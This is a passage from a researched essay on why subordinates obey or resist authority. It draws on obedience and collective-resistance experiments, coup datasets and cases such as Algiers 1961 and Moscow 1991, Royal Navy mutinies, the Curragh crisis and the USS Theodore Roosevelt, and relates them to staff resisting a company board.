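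The doctor's known name is unlikely to have led nurses to refuse by making the order less credible, although it may have made it easier to ring back and check. The main remaining explanations for the refusals are the familiar drug and the colleagues. Some of Hofling's nurses never noticed that the dose was too high, and a familiar drug would have helped them. But Simply Psychology reports that about half of those who complied had noticed and went ahead anyway, because they assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They would have needed enough confidence in their own knowledge to think that the doctor was wrong, and either experience with the drug or a colleague's opinion could have given them that confidence.

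To separate the effect of knowing the drug from the effect of being able to ask colleagues, a researcher would need four groups of nurses, one for each combination. The two studies supply only two of those groups, 11 years apart and in different hospitals. They do show that nurses' deference to doctors varies. They also weaken the claim that hierarchy alone explains Hofling's results, since nobody asked his nurses whether they felt that responsibility had passed to the doctor.

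A similar experiment tested pilots without giving them an order to obey. In *Study of Simulated Airline Pilot Incapacitation*, Harper, Kidera and Cullen (1971) had airline captains feign subtle incapacitation during the final approach in a flight simulator. About a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take control. Some first officers may have hesitated to challenge the captain, and others may have recognized the problem too late, but the crashes alone do not show which happened. Both possibilities matter to anyone who relies on subordinates to step in, because permission to overrule a senior colleague does little for someone who has not yet recognized that anything is wrong.

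### Resisting a leader together

The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui studied when real participants, unlike Milgram's scripted rebels, manage to resist together. In their game, one person plays a leader and two play responders. The leader can take 6 units from one responder, the victim. Of these, 3 are destroyed, the leader keeps 2, and the other responder, the beneficiary, gets 1. The attempt fails only if both responders challenge it, and each responder who challenges pays a cost whether or not the challenge works.

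A beneficiary who cares only about money will never challenge, so a victim who expects this will not challenge either. Messages between the two should make no difference, because the victim has no reason to believe a selfish beneficiary's promise to help.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested 522 students in the United States and Australia on eight versions of a game in which two responders can challenge a leader who tries to exploit them. When the groups changed every round and responders could not communicate, leaders divided and exploited them 92.5 percent of the time in the later rounds. The figure fell to 75.3 percent when responders could privately tell each other whether they intended to challenge, and to below 45 percent when the same three people also stayed together for the whole session.

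The beneficiary's message mattered most. Joint resistance occurred in no more than 4 percent of cases when she did not signal that she would resist, and in 48 to 70 percent when both signalled it. In the ferry company, the beneficiary might be a head of operations whom the board has just promised a promotion. Her signature on the director's petition would be more informative than that of a captain the board has threatened with dismissal, because she has more to gain by keeping quiet.

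Free conversation seems to promote joint resistance better than a simple statement of intent. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer*, found that successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 percent when responders could write whatever they liked. Being able to write their own messages helped more than being able to exchange several. If a board expects staff not to organize because they are unsure what their colleagues intend, staff may therefore overcome that obstacle as soon as they open a group chat.

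Keeping groups together without letting them talk had weaker and less consistent effects, partly because leaders retaliated. In one set of repeated games, the beneficiary alone resisted the leader's opening move nine times, and in eight of those cases the leader later made that person the victim. When Cason and Mui then shuffled the responders' labels each round so that the leader could not tell who had resisted, joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent.

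In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007), responders wrote different messages when they knew the leader could read them, and leaders used the messages to choose their targets.

These results refine the prediction about visibility. Being visible to one another helps people act together, but being visible to the person they oppose can stop them. A petition in the canteen makes signatories visible to both. Organizers who collect names privately and publish them only when they have several hundred can reassure later signatories without exposing the early ones. A board or a leader could also divide the opposition, for instance by offering some departments a better deal than others.

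The game's results may not change much when each player is a department rather than one person. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) found the same rates of resistance and exploitation whether groups or individuals made the decisions. A more serious difference between the game and real organizations is that the leader in the game is plainly taking other people's money, while staff who resist a safety decision may disagree about whether anyone has wronged them. The game also has no outsiders whom joint resistance could harm.

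### What makes people help an authority

Whether staff help a board may also depend on what they think the board stands to gain. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority*, Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015) gave one participant the power to punish another for how much he contributed to a shared fund. The remaining participants could help or hinder the punishment. When they could see the authority's decisions clearly, they were more willing to help an authority who received a fixed salary than one who kept the penalties. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for differences in the helpers' own financial incentives. Making the decisions harder to see reduced support for the salaried authority but not for the one who kept the penalties.

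A board whose members hold no shares in the company resembles the salaried authority. If the comparison holds, the board starts with an advantage over a leader who will profit from the disputed project, but it may lose that advantage by acting in secret. This would be a problem for safety bodies, because their evidence is often confidential.

Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2022) point out in *Identifying legitimacy* that legitimacy is hard to isolate because whatever makes an authority seem more legitimate usually changes people's incentives too. Herz and Zihlmann (2024) found a way around this in *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority*, using a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. In their version, the principal can keep the right to choose a project or hand it to the agent.

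If the principal keeps the right to decide, searching raises the agent's earnings only when the principal has found nothing and accepts the agent's favourite. The agent's payment from the principal's favourite therefore doesn't affect his financial incentive to search. Yet when the experimenters cut that payment, agents saw the principal's decision to keep control as less legitimate and put in about 7 percent less effort. The agents whose view of the decision's legitimacy changed most tended to reduce their effort most.

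The seven percent loss is modest and resembles the quiet non-compliance Barnard described more than open revolt. But an organization may suffer from it for months after a contested decision, even though the decision formally stands.

*Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports experiments in which participants thought less of an authority, and were less willing to obey it, when it punished an act they considered acceptable. A board that dismisses a leader for something the staff admire may therefore damage the authority it needs to enforce the dismissal. These results cast doubt on the idea that people will accept an unpopular decision if the procedure is fair, although none of the experiments tested whether a fair hearing can offset a disliked result.

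An authority can nevertheless pass some of its power to a person with no standing. When Milgram's experimenter left another apparent volunteer in charge of choosing the shocks, 11 of 20 teachers followed that person to 450 volts, compared with four of 20 when the volunteer proposed a system without having been put in charge. Haslam and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the absence of a clear instruction from the experimenter rather than to the volunteer's lack of status. This suggests that when a board appoints an interim chief executive, stating exactly what that person may decide could matter more than finding someone famous.

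### Strangers with little to lose

The captain's bet from the previous section depends heavily on L, the loss from having backed the losing side, and in these experiments L is close to zero. Milgram paid his participants for turning up, and they could expect never to see the experimenter again. Cason and Mui's American participants typically earned between $25 and $40, so even a disastrous choice cost a few dollars. By contrast, an employee who signs a petition against a board may lose a salary, a visa or a reputation in a small industry, and one who refuses may have to work for years beside colleagues who remember it.

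The ties missing from these experiments could change the results in either direction. A long relationship with a leader gives staff a reason to defy the board, but also information about whether the leader takes safety seriously. Staff who own shares in the company may side with whoever seems more likely to protect the share price. Experimenters can recruit friends, as Milgram did for one version, and pay participants according to what their group achieves, but they cannot randomly assign people to spend ten years working for the same leader, or to hold a stake that could buy a house but would become worthless if the leader left.

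## Coups that failed for lack of support

Officers who choose sides in a military coup can lose their careers, freedom or lives, so the stakes are higher than in laboratory experiments. There have been hundreds of coups, and scholars have tried to list them all, including the failures.

A coup attempt resembles a contested dismissal. The government has formal authority over its army, as a board has over its staff, but the plotters need soldiers to follow them instead, out of loyalty to a commander or for any of the other motives behind the ferry captains' petition. The government survives if enough of the officers who command troops but had no part in the plot decline to join. An officer who waits helps the government, because plotters usually move first and need people to act, whereas staff who wait out a dismissal may help either side.

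### Battles, elections and coordination games

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) is a study of why some coups succeed and others fail. According to his Naval War College faculty profile, it draws on 300 hours of interviews and a statistical analysis of 471 coup attempts. The attempts took place between 1950 and 2000. Singh, as quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), defines a coup attempt as an explicit action by some part of the military, police or security forces to overthrow the government. He counts an attempt as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and the new government is substantively different.

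In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) describes the three accounts of coups that Singh compares. In the first, a coup is a battle, and the side with better tactics and more force wins. Edward Luttwak's handbook on coups, the best-known work of this kind, emphasizes speed, secrecy and intelligence. Singh objects that both sides want to rule the country without ruining it, so they avoid using their full force and usually flee or surrender when events turn against them.

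In the second account, a coup is a kind of election among officers, won by the side that persuades more of them that it is right. Singh rejects this too, mainly because of what officers in Ghana told him. He prefers a third account, in which a coup is a coordination game. Each officer tries to join the side he thinks the others will join, so an unpopular plot can succeed and a popular one can fail.

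Singh studied seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and interviewed officers who had fought on both sides. Most said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They had tried to join the likely winner, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reports that they were unwilling to sacrifice subordinates to a lost cause or to start a firefight between comrades. In the Democracy Paradox podcast interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh adds that some officers backed the side that was starting to win, even though they preferred the other, because they feared a civil war.

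Few people are proud of having followed the crowd, so this testimony is more convincing than the denials of Milgram's participants, who said that rebellious colleagues had not swayed them. But an officer who backed a failed coup may find it safer to say that he misjudged the odds than that he wanted the government gone. Singh found motives very hard to establish. Some officers convincingly told him that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he later learned that they had begun plotting years earlier.

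### Making a fact

If officers join whichever side they expect to win, plotters can succeed by making them expect the coup to win. Singh calls this "making a fact". The plotters try to convince officers that most of the army has already joined and that any resistance is minor. Officers who believe this join the coup, which makes the claim true.

Plotters often head for the radio station because a broadcast reaches every barracks at once and so creates common knowledge. Singh advises the speaker to announce that the coup has already succeeded rather than explain why it is just.

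In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) turn this kind of reasoning into a model they can fit to coup records. Let θ be the share of potential participants that a coup needs to succeed. Each potential participant faces the captain's bet, in which joining gains him b if the coup succeeds and loses him k if it fails, so he joins when he puts the chance of success above k / (b + k). Nobody knows θ exactly, so each person relies on his own rough impression of the government's strength and joins if the government seems weaker than some cut-off.

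In the ferry example, a unanimous petition and an empty one were both stable. Under the model's conditions, small private errors about θ leave only one stable outcome. An officer whose impression lies exactly at the cut-off cannot tell whether most colleagues see a weaker government than he does or a stronger one. He therefore treats every level of participation as equally likely, and gives a coup that needs a share θ a chance of 1 − θ. Setting this equal to k / (b + k) gives the tipping point

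θ* = b / (b + k).

With b = 1 and k = 4, the coup succeeds only if it needs a fifth of the officers or fewer. If k falls to 0.5, it succeeds even if it needs up to two-thirds of them. A public broadcast complicates this result because it gives everyone the same impression at the same moment. If officers rely on it heavily enough, more than one outcome can again be stable, and what the speaker says may determine which one occurs.

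### How often governments survive

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, built the list of coup attempts that most later research uses. They merged 14 earlier datasets into 2,141 possible events and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They kept only illegal and overt attempts by the military or other state elites to unseat the chief executive. This definition excludes popular uprisings, mutinies over pay and leaders who seize extra powers, as South Korea's president attempted in December 2024. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

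In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) extended the record of coup attempts to 2017, raised the threshold to ten days and identified who led each attempt. They distinguish "elite officers", such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, from "combat officers", who have no share in political power.

| List | Attempts | Successful |
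|---|---|---|
| Singh, 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 (51%) |
| Powell and Thyne, 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 (50%) |
| Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 (48%) |
| of which led by elite officers | 191 | 146 (76%) |
| of which led by combat officers | 286 | 83 (29%) |

By late 2024, Powell and Thyne's updated list had 491 coup attempts, of which 245 had succeeded, so the success rate was still almost exactly half. These lists include attempts that failed within hours but leave out plots that never became overt. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours partly because governments invent them to justify repression.

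The gap between the two groups of officers is the most useful figure here for anyone designing a governing body. Singh had already found that a coup's chance of success rises with its leaders' rank. He sorted plotters into top (usually generals), middle (majors to colonels) and bottom (captains and below) ranks, and argued that senior officers have the connections and credibility to make a coup's outcome look settled.

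Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, offers a simpler explanation, that higher rank may just bring more firepower. But the officers in Singh's middle group command the fighting units. A chief of staff can send more tanks than a colonel can, but only if the colonels obey him, so his advantage also depends on what they expect of one another. Egypt shows that an officer's political position can change while his rank stays the same. Colonel Nasser led the 1952 coup as a political outsider, so Albrecht and colleagues classify it as a combat officers' coup. He was still a colonel when he led another in 1954, but they count that one as an elite coup because he had joined the ruling junta.

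If the same pattern held in a company, a few executives would be more dangerous to a board than a much larger number of junior staff. The pattern supports the prediction about the senior layer, though senior plotters may also succeed more often because they are better at choosing when to act.

### Algiers, April 1961

By 1961 France had been fighting Algerian nationalists for more than six years. In a January referendum, about three-quarters of voters approved President Charles de Gaulle's policy of letting Algeria decide its own future. Many career officers thought he was betraying the settlers in Algeria and the soldiers who had died there.

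On the night of 21 April 1961, Foreign Legion paratroopers seized the main government buildings and the radio station in Algiers and arrested the commander-in-chief. Four retired generals led the revolt. Two of them, Maurice Challe and Raoul Salan, had commanded the French army in Algeria, but neither still had formal authority over any soldier. Any influence they had over the troops came from reputation and personal ties, which makes the revolt an unusually clear contest between informal loyalty and formal authority.

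The next morning the rebels falsely announced on the radio that the army had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara, hoping the announcement would help make it true. Challe spent much of the following two days trying to win over the regional commanders. Some regiments joined him. General Henri de Pouilly, who commanded in Oran, refused and moved his headquarters away from the rebels to avoid a fight. Other officers gave vague answers and waited.

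De Gaulle spoke on television and radio on the evening of 23 April, wearing his old general's uniform. He dismissed the plotters as a handful of retired generals, forbade every soldier to carry out their orders, and announced he was taking emergency powers under the constitution. The rebels held the Algiers radio station, but they could not stop conscripts from listening to French broadcasts on transistor radios.

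Most of the French soldiers in Algeria during the generals' revolt of April 1961 were conscripts who wanted to finish their service and go home. They heard President de Gaulle's speech against the revolt together in their barracks, and each knew that his comrades and officers had heard it too. In some units they then refused orders, disabled vehicles or locked up officers who supported the revolt. Air force crews flew transport planes back to France so the rebels could not use them to land paratroopers near Paris. An officer who had been waiting to choose a side could now cite a direct order from the head of state, and he had reason to doubt that his men would follow him into a revolt. General Challe, one of the revolt's leaders, gave himself up on 26 April.

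The broadcast probably hastened the collapse, but Pouilly had refused before de Gaulle spoke, and the rebels had never won over the senior officers. Several other predictors favoured the government. Career officers who joined had no other army to go to if they lost, and the conscripts had lives in France to return to. The referendum gave de Gaulle a justification that did not depend on his rank, and soldiers learned from their radios that they were not alone. Each of the four generals had already been replaced once, while many French people thought de Gaulle irreplaceable. Outside enforcement was weak, however, because Paris had few reliable troops and no higher body could enforce its orders in Algiers. De Gaulle kept his policy and his power to make the next decision, and Algeria became independent in July 1962.

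### Moscow, August 1991

The plotters in Moscow held most of the formal posts. On 18 August 1991 President Mikhail Gorbachev refused to approve a state of emergency, and a group that included the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB security service confined him to his holiday house in Crimea. The next morning they sent tanks into the capital and announced that he was ill. According to The Strategy Bridge, Singh chose the case because the coup should have succeeded easily, given the high command's support.

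The plotters' first failure was to leave their rival Boris Yeltsin free. Voters had elected him president of the Russian republic in June, and he was at his country house outside Moscow. Members of Alpha, a KGB special unit, were nearby, but nobody ordered them to arrest him. He drove to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank outside and declared the takeover illegal. State television showed the scene that evening, after a press conference at which the vice-president's hands had trembled.

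The parliament gave opponents of the coup a place to gather where others could see how many they were. Tens of thousands of people built barricades around it, and a few tank crews switched sides to defend it. On 20 August Yeltsin declared himself commander of all Soviet forces on Russian soil until lawful government returned. An officer who disliked his orders could now refuse them and say he was obeying a president.

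The plotters against Gorbachev prepared to storm the Russian parliament building on the night of 20 August 1991. The KGB's Alpha unit was to lead the attack, but its officers balked. The commander of the airborne forces and other senior officers delayed or kept their troops away without announcing that they were changing sides. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby, but the assault never came. The defence ministry ordered the troops out of Moscow on 21 August, and Gorbachev flew back that night.

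According to Singh, as Orbach summarizes him, the plotters were much stronger than Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that anyone would obey them and called off the attack. As in Milgram's experiment with contradictory orders, two authorities disagreed and people stopped, which was all Yeltsin needed.

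Visibility and the conduct of senior officers again mattered most, although here the senior officers failed their own superiors by hesitating. Yeltsin also gave officers another government to serve. The plotters' story about Gorbachev's health was a weak justification, and they had no lawful procedure to cite. Foreign governments condemned them but could not force anyone in Moscow to act. The plotters had no leader whom soldiers or the public thought indispensable, while Yeltsin had recently been elected.

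Powell and Thyne count this coup as a failure because Gorbachev was out of power for only three days. He returned to office, but real power moved to Yeltsin, who had led the resistance, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December. If a governing body needs a popular ally to rescue it, staff may afterwards take their orders from the ally.

### Objections to the coordination account

Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters strike as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate measures their balance of risk and reward and reveals little about the governments they attack. Under the joining condition, plotters who would gain as much as they could lose will strike once their chance of success reaches one half. About half of their coups will then succeed whether governments are strong or weak, though stronger governments will face fewer attempts.

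Baker and colleagues observe that coup attempts have become rarer while the success rate has stayed fairly stable, which is what Capozza's argument implies. They also list other possible causes, such as weaker incentives to rebel. Selection could also explain part of the difference between generals and junior officers, if generals have more to lose and wait for better odds. A board that has defeated every open challenge should therefore not assume it is strong, because its most capable opponents may still be waiting.

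A confident broadcast may also result from the plotters' strength rather than create it. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the messaging well enough to discourage senior officers from resisting, yet mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them. The Strategy Bridge calls it odd that Singh uses this case to support his theory, since loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. It suggests that plotters may be able to spread a convincing message only when the army already doubts the government's legitimacy.

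Later events have further weakened the case for seizing the radio station. Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster in July 2016, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In December 2025, armed men announced on Benin's state television that they had taken power, but the government regained full control a day later, according to QOSHE's *Coup contagion?* (2025). A company's staff have even more ways to reach one another, so neither side in a dispute is likely to control what they hear.

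Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, finds that coups between 1950 and 2017 were more likely to succeed when plotters captured the incumbent leader. This partly supports the battle account, but it also fits the coordination account, because a captured leader cannot easily tell the army that he is still in charge.

Orbach mainly criticizes Singh for giving ideology too little weight. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers occupied much of the city centre, and undecided officers had begun to think the rebels might win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Because officers regarded him as divine, even sympathetic generals could no longer support the rebels. A coordination theorist would say that the order changed what officers expected of one another, but it could do so only because they already shared a belief about whom they must obey. A board cannot rely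 on such a belief when it makes its announcement if its staff have never thought of it as the final authority.

The comparison with companies is weakest on the risk of bloodshed. Sutton notes that Singh's theory depends on both factions caring more about avoiding fighting within the army than about their own politics. Fear of such fighting pushes officers to side with the likely winner and leads plotters to abandon attacks they might have won. Nobody expects violence over a dismissed chief executive, so a board and a leader can dispute the decision for weeks without the same pressure to settle. The nearest equivalent is the purser's fear that the ferry company will collapse. But a rival firm can remove that fear by offering everyone a job, and nobody can make a comparable offer to an officer facing a civil war.

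## Mutinies and refusals in armed forces

Mutineers usually want something narrower than a change of government, such as back pay, edible food or a different captain, which makes them more like employees who defy a board than coup plotters are. The coup lists in the previous section record only attempts, so they can't show why one force rebels while another puts up with similar treatment. *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion* (Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood, 2015) makes that comparison for the Royal Navy between 1740 and 1820.

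### Ships that mutinied and ships that did not

The researchers counted a mutiny when a crew seized its ship or collectively stopped it from operating. They found 62, excluding the fleet-wide revolts of 1797. In 45 of them the crew in effect went on strike, and in 17 it took the ship to escape from the navy. For comparison, they drew 284 ships at random, each in a particular year, from a list of about 4,400, and 179 had records complete enough to use. They then used logbooks and crew lists to work out what had happened on every ship over one year, which for a mutinous ship was the year before the mutiny.

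Epidemiologists use this case-control design to study rare diseases. It gets around the problem that dramatic events enter the record more often than quiet ones. Let a and b be the numbers of mutinous and peaceful ships that had an outbreak of disease, and c and d the numbers that did not. If researchers include a share p of the mutinous ships and a share q of the peaceful ones, the ratio between the two groups' odds of mutiny is

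(p·a / q·b) / (p·c / q·d) = a·d / b·c

so p and q cancel out. The result holds only if a ship's chance of entering the sample does not also depend on whether it had an outbreak. Hechter and colleagues could not test that directly, but the ships with missing records were about the same size and class as the ones they kept. The design cannot show how common mutiny was.

The study separates two kinds of grievance. Structural grievances come with a person's position, which for a seaman meant low pay, crowding, flogging and forced recruitment, among other things. Incidental grievances come from events he had no reason to expect, such as an epidemic, a grounding or a sudden cut in rations. The table shows multipliers of the odds, calculated from the coefficients of the first version of the model to include both kinds of grievance.

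| Condition during the year | Odds of mutiny multiplied by about |
|---|---|
| A further 10 percent of the crew sick | 8 |
| Rations cut for more than a day | 7 |
| Last year of a war, when release and back pay were often late | 6 |
| An accident at sea | 5 |
| One more lash per man | 1.2 |

Forced recruitment, crowding and service in foreign waters made no clear difference to the odds of mutiny, although the British public of the time deplored them. A rise of 34 pence a month in real wages, the amount Parliament granted in 1797, was associated with a fall of more than a third in those odds. The size of the association with sickness is the least certain. When the researchers estimated the missing data statistically, the multiplier fell from about 8 to between 3 and 4, which is still large.

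Going from no flogging to about three lashes per man slightly lowered the probability of mutiny, but well above that level, each additional lash raised it by more than the last. Seamen accepted punishment as part of naval life but objected when a captain used it cruelly or for trivial offences. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence on sickness, because it also shrank when the researchers filled gaps in the data.

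### How captains lost their crews

Pfaff and Hechter (2020) argue in *The Genesis of Rebellion* that crews rebelled when they thought the officers were governing the ship incompetently, recklessly or without regard for the crew's welfare. *Social Order and the Genesis of Rebellion*, their summary of the project, calls failed governance the largest single factor in these mutinies. They argue that accounts like William Bligh's give too much weight to personalities. Bligh, whose crew on the *Bounty* rebelled in 1789, blamed the attractions of Tahiti and a conspiracy led by a junior officer, Fletcher Christian.

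Seamen called mistreatment "ill-usage". In 1799 the crew of the *Impeteux* refused to sail until they could deliver a letter to their admiral complaining of their captain's floggings and his treatment of the sick. The crew of the *Blanche* rose against a captain before he had taken command. His formal authority was intact, but he had lost the crew's support because of his reputation for ill-usage on other ships.

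Treating sickness as a sign of bad governance is an interpretation, though. The researchers measured how many men fell ill, and a careful captain could have an unlucky voyage. They answer that crews acted on their beliefs about who was to blame, whether or not they were right, and that good commanders such as Nelson did keep their ships healthier. The court records only partly support this argument. Mutineers most often complained of cruelty or excessive discipline, followed by wages and food, and sickness does not appear as a separate motive in the researchers' count. Sickness may have made crews angrier about their other grievances.

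Crews also had few other ways to be heard. A seaman who wanted to complain about his officers had to hand his petition to those same officers, who typically ignored it. This may explain why the odds of mutiny were about six times as high on ships sailing with a fleet or squadron as on ships sailing alone. A crew in harbour could stop work and appeal over the captain's head to an admiral. Mutineers achieved at least one of their aims in about half the cases, although the navy hanged or severely flogged convicted men in more than two-thirds of them.

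This implies that staff may turn against a modern board even without a charismatic rival to draw them away. If a ferry company's board ignored crews' reports of faulty lifeboats for years, the captains have reason to doubt it when it says it is dismissing the director for safety. A board might also do everything well and still be blamed for an accident, as some ships' captains probably were for disease.

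The leaders of these mutinies came disproportionately from the middle of the hierarchy. Petty officers, the experienced seamen who ran daily work, made up 13 percent of the crews but about 30 percent of the 199 men whom the navy named as leaders. They correspond roughly to supervisors, a level below the senior layer. Crews also used the "round robin", a petition signed in a circle, with the names running outward like the spokes of a wheel, so that officers could not tell who had signed first. Each man could see how many others had committed themselves, and if he broke his word he would lose his reputation among people he could not avoid.

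### The Nore, 1797

In April 1797 the crews of 16 large warships at Spithead, off Portsmouth, refused to sail. They stayed united for a month and won higher pay, better food and a royal pardon. On 12 May a second mutiny began at the Nore, an anchorage in the Thames estuary, and eventually spread to 33 ships. The Nore crews asked for more than the Spithead crews had won, including shore leave and the right to seek the removal of abusive officers. The government conceded nothing, and the mutiny had collapsed by mid-June. The navy hanged more than two dozen men.

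*The Problem of Solidarity in Insurgent Collective Action* (Pfaff, Hechter and Corcoran, 2016) examines why some crews in the Nore mutiny gave up much sooner than others. The leaders made every seaman swear an oath of loyalty to the mutiny. The oath was a promise for the activists but closer to a trap for reluctant seamen, whom the government could hang for swearing it and the mutineers could hang for breaking it. Mutineers rigged nooses on the yardarms, flogged opponents and fired on ships that tried to leave. But they did not rule by fear alone. At his trial, William Gregory, one of the leaders, asked how a committee of twelve could have commanded a crew that six times as many officers could not.

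The leaders also controlled the news. They knew that the pay rise won at Spithead would apply to the whole navy and that the king's pardon covered crews who returned to duty, but they hid this from the men or called it a fraud. Loyal officers tried to read the pardon aloud. Pfaff and colleagues estimate that once a crew had heard it, its daily risk of abandoning the mutiny was 2.8 times as high. Each ship that had already left raised that risk for the others by about 17 percent. A larger core of activists seems to have kept a crew in the mutiny longer, although a sample of 33 ships is barely large enough to support that result.

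The pardon's effect is probably somewhat overstated. An officer could read a proclamation to the crew only where the mutineers were too weak to stop him, and such a ship might have left the mutiny soon anyway. The researchers allowed for the share of activists aboard and found no pattern in the timing of the readings that would explain the result, which removes part of this doubt.

An amnesty can therefore weaken a revolt or encourage it, depending on its terms. In the captain's bet, a promise not to punish signatories makes signing safer. The pardon at the Nore protected men who went back to work, so it made leaving the mutiny safer. A board facing a mass petition could offer protection to anyone who withdraws their name, and tell all staff directly rather than rely on the petition's organizers to pass on the offer.

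The first two ships to leave the mutiny, the *Clyde* and the *San Fiorenzo*, had long-serving captains whom their crews liked. Both had low rates of flogging and desertion in the year before the mutiny. When the *Clyde*'s captain read the pardon, his men gave three cheers and sailed out under fire. The personal loyalty these captains had earned before the mutiny restored their formal authority.

### The Curragh, March 1914

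In early 1914 the British government was about to give Ireland its own parliament, a policy known as Home Rule. Many Protestants in the northern province of Ulster wanted to stay under direct British rule, and about 100,000 had joined a private army, the Ulster Volunteers. The government feared raids on its weapons stores in Ulster and decided to send troops there.

On 20 March Sir Arthur Paget, who commanded the army in Ireland, briefed his senior officers in Dublin. According to Mulvagh, in *The Curragh Crisis, March 1914*, he told them that officers who lived in Ulster could "disappear" during the operation and that the army would dismiss any others who would not take part. Brigadier-General Hubert Gough, who led a cavalry brigade based mainly at the Curragh camp, put the choice to his own officers. Mulvagh counts 60 of the 70 officers as prepared to accept dismissal rather than serve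 against Ulster, while The Irish Times' *Remembering the Curragh Mutiny, March 1914* gives 59.

The officers did not disobey an order, because Paget had asked them about one he had not yet given. The war secretary, J. E. B. Seely, later told the House of Commons that Gough had said he would have gone to Belfast without question if ordered, and that the army had carried out the planned troop movements without difficulty (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 March 1914 vol 60 cc392-458*, 1914). A plain order to march might have fallen within what Barnard called the zone of indifference. Paget instead made each officer decide, on the same day as his colleagues and already knowing his brigadier's view.

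The War Office summoned Gough to London and prepared to replace him. Gough told Seely that he had expected an attack on Ulster, and he asked for a written statement of what the army would have to do. The Cabinet approved a short text, but Seely had missed part of the discussion because he was reporting to the king. After the meeting broke up, he added two paragraphs stating that the government could use troops anywhere to keep order but had no intention of using them to crush political opposition to Home Rule. Gough then asked the head of the army, Sir John French, whether this meant that he would not have to force Home Rule on Ulster. French wrote on the document, "I should read it so."

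The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, repudiated the added paragraphs within days. Seely, French and the army's adjutant-general, Sir John Spencer Ewart, resigned, but Gough kept his brigade. Asquith took over the War Office. An MP quoted in Hansard's *HC Deb 16 April 1914 vol 61 cc464-72* (1914) pointed out that one minister, Lord Morley, still stood by the two paragraphs as his own view of the government's policy.

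The government had formally kept its authority by withdrawing the promise and moving the troops, but Mulvagh concludes that it could no longer use the army as it saw fit to carry out its policies in Britain and Ireland. In April the Ulster Volunteers landed a large shipment of rifles at Larne, confident that the army would not move against them. Irish nationalists began arming too. Gough's defenders thought he had prevented a civil war, but nobody can say whether the original plan would have started one.

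Loyalty to Gough is hard to separate from sympathy for Ulster, which was common among army officers. His example seems to have mattered, though most officers in Ireland did not openly side with him. Major-General Sir Charles Fergusson, who commanded an infantry division there, sympathized with Ulster but told his units that their duty was to obey whichever party was in power, and they remained obedient.

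### The *Theodore Roosevelt*, 2020

Sailors on the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* began testing positive for COVID-19 in late March 2020. The ship, with about 4,800 people aboard, docked at Guam, where the Navy was slow to find enough suitable rooms for quarantine. On 30 March the captain, Brett Crozier, emailed a four-page letter to three admirals and several other officers. He asked to move nearly the whole crew ashore and wrote that sailors did not need to die in peacetime. The San Francisco Chronicle published the letter the next day.

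Acting Navy Secretary Thomas Modly relieved Crozier of command on 2 April, saying Crozier had sent the letter too widely and over an insecure system. Hundreds of sailors crowded the hangar deck to see him off, clapping and chanting his name, and their videos quickly spread online. Modly then flew to Guam and told the crew over the ship's loudspeakers that Crozier was "too naive or too stupid" to command if he had not expected the letter to leak. A recording of the speech also leaked, and Modly resigned on 7 April.

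On 24 April the Navy's top officer, Admiral Michael Gilday, recommended giving Crozier his ship back. The Navy's new acting secretary ordered a fuller investigation instead. On 19 June Gilday announced that Crozier would not return and would never command again. The investigators had found him slow to move sailors to available places ashore and criticized him for releasing others from quarantine aboard. More than 1,200 of the crew had caught the virus by then, and one had died. Crozier's removal stood, and its main repercussion was Modly's resignation.

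In the old Royal Navy, the risk of mutiny rose sharply once about 10 percent of a crew was too sick to work. About a quarter of the *Theodore Roosevelt*'s crew tested positive and roughly 15 percent developed symptoms, but these figures are not directly comparable with the Royal Navy's because a sailor with symptoms was not always unfit for duty. The sailors also did not blame their captain for the outbreak and saw him as the person trying to get them off the ship. His superiors removed him, but after his letter the Navy also moved most of the crew ashore, which addressed the grievance that might have led the sailors who cheered him to refuse orders.

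### Why one government gave way and the Navy did not

| Predictor | Curragh, 1914 | *Theodore Roosevelt*, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside options | Officers could resign, and many cavalrymen had private incomes | Sailors could not legally quit |
| Visibility of others' choices | High, as officers decided together within a day | High, as sailors cheered in public and on video |
| Senior layer | Gough and most of his officers refused, and the head of the army helped them | Officers accepted the removal and argued about it through official channels |
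| Reasons and fair procedure | Poor, with a confused spoken ultimatum | Poor at first, then an investigation with published findings |
| Outside enforcement | Weak, because the government's means of force was the army itself | Strong, through military courts and the rest of the armed forces |
| Replaceability | Gough was replaceable, but most of a brigade's officers were not | The Navy at once sent a former captain of the same ship |

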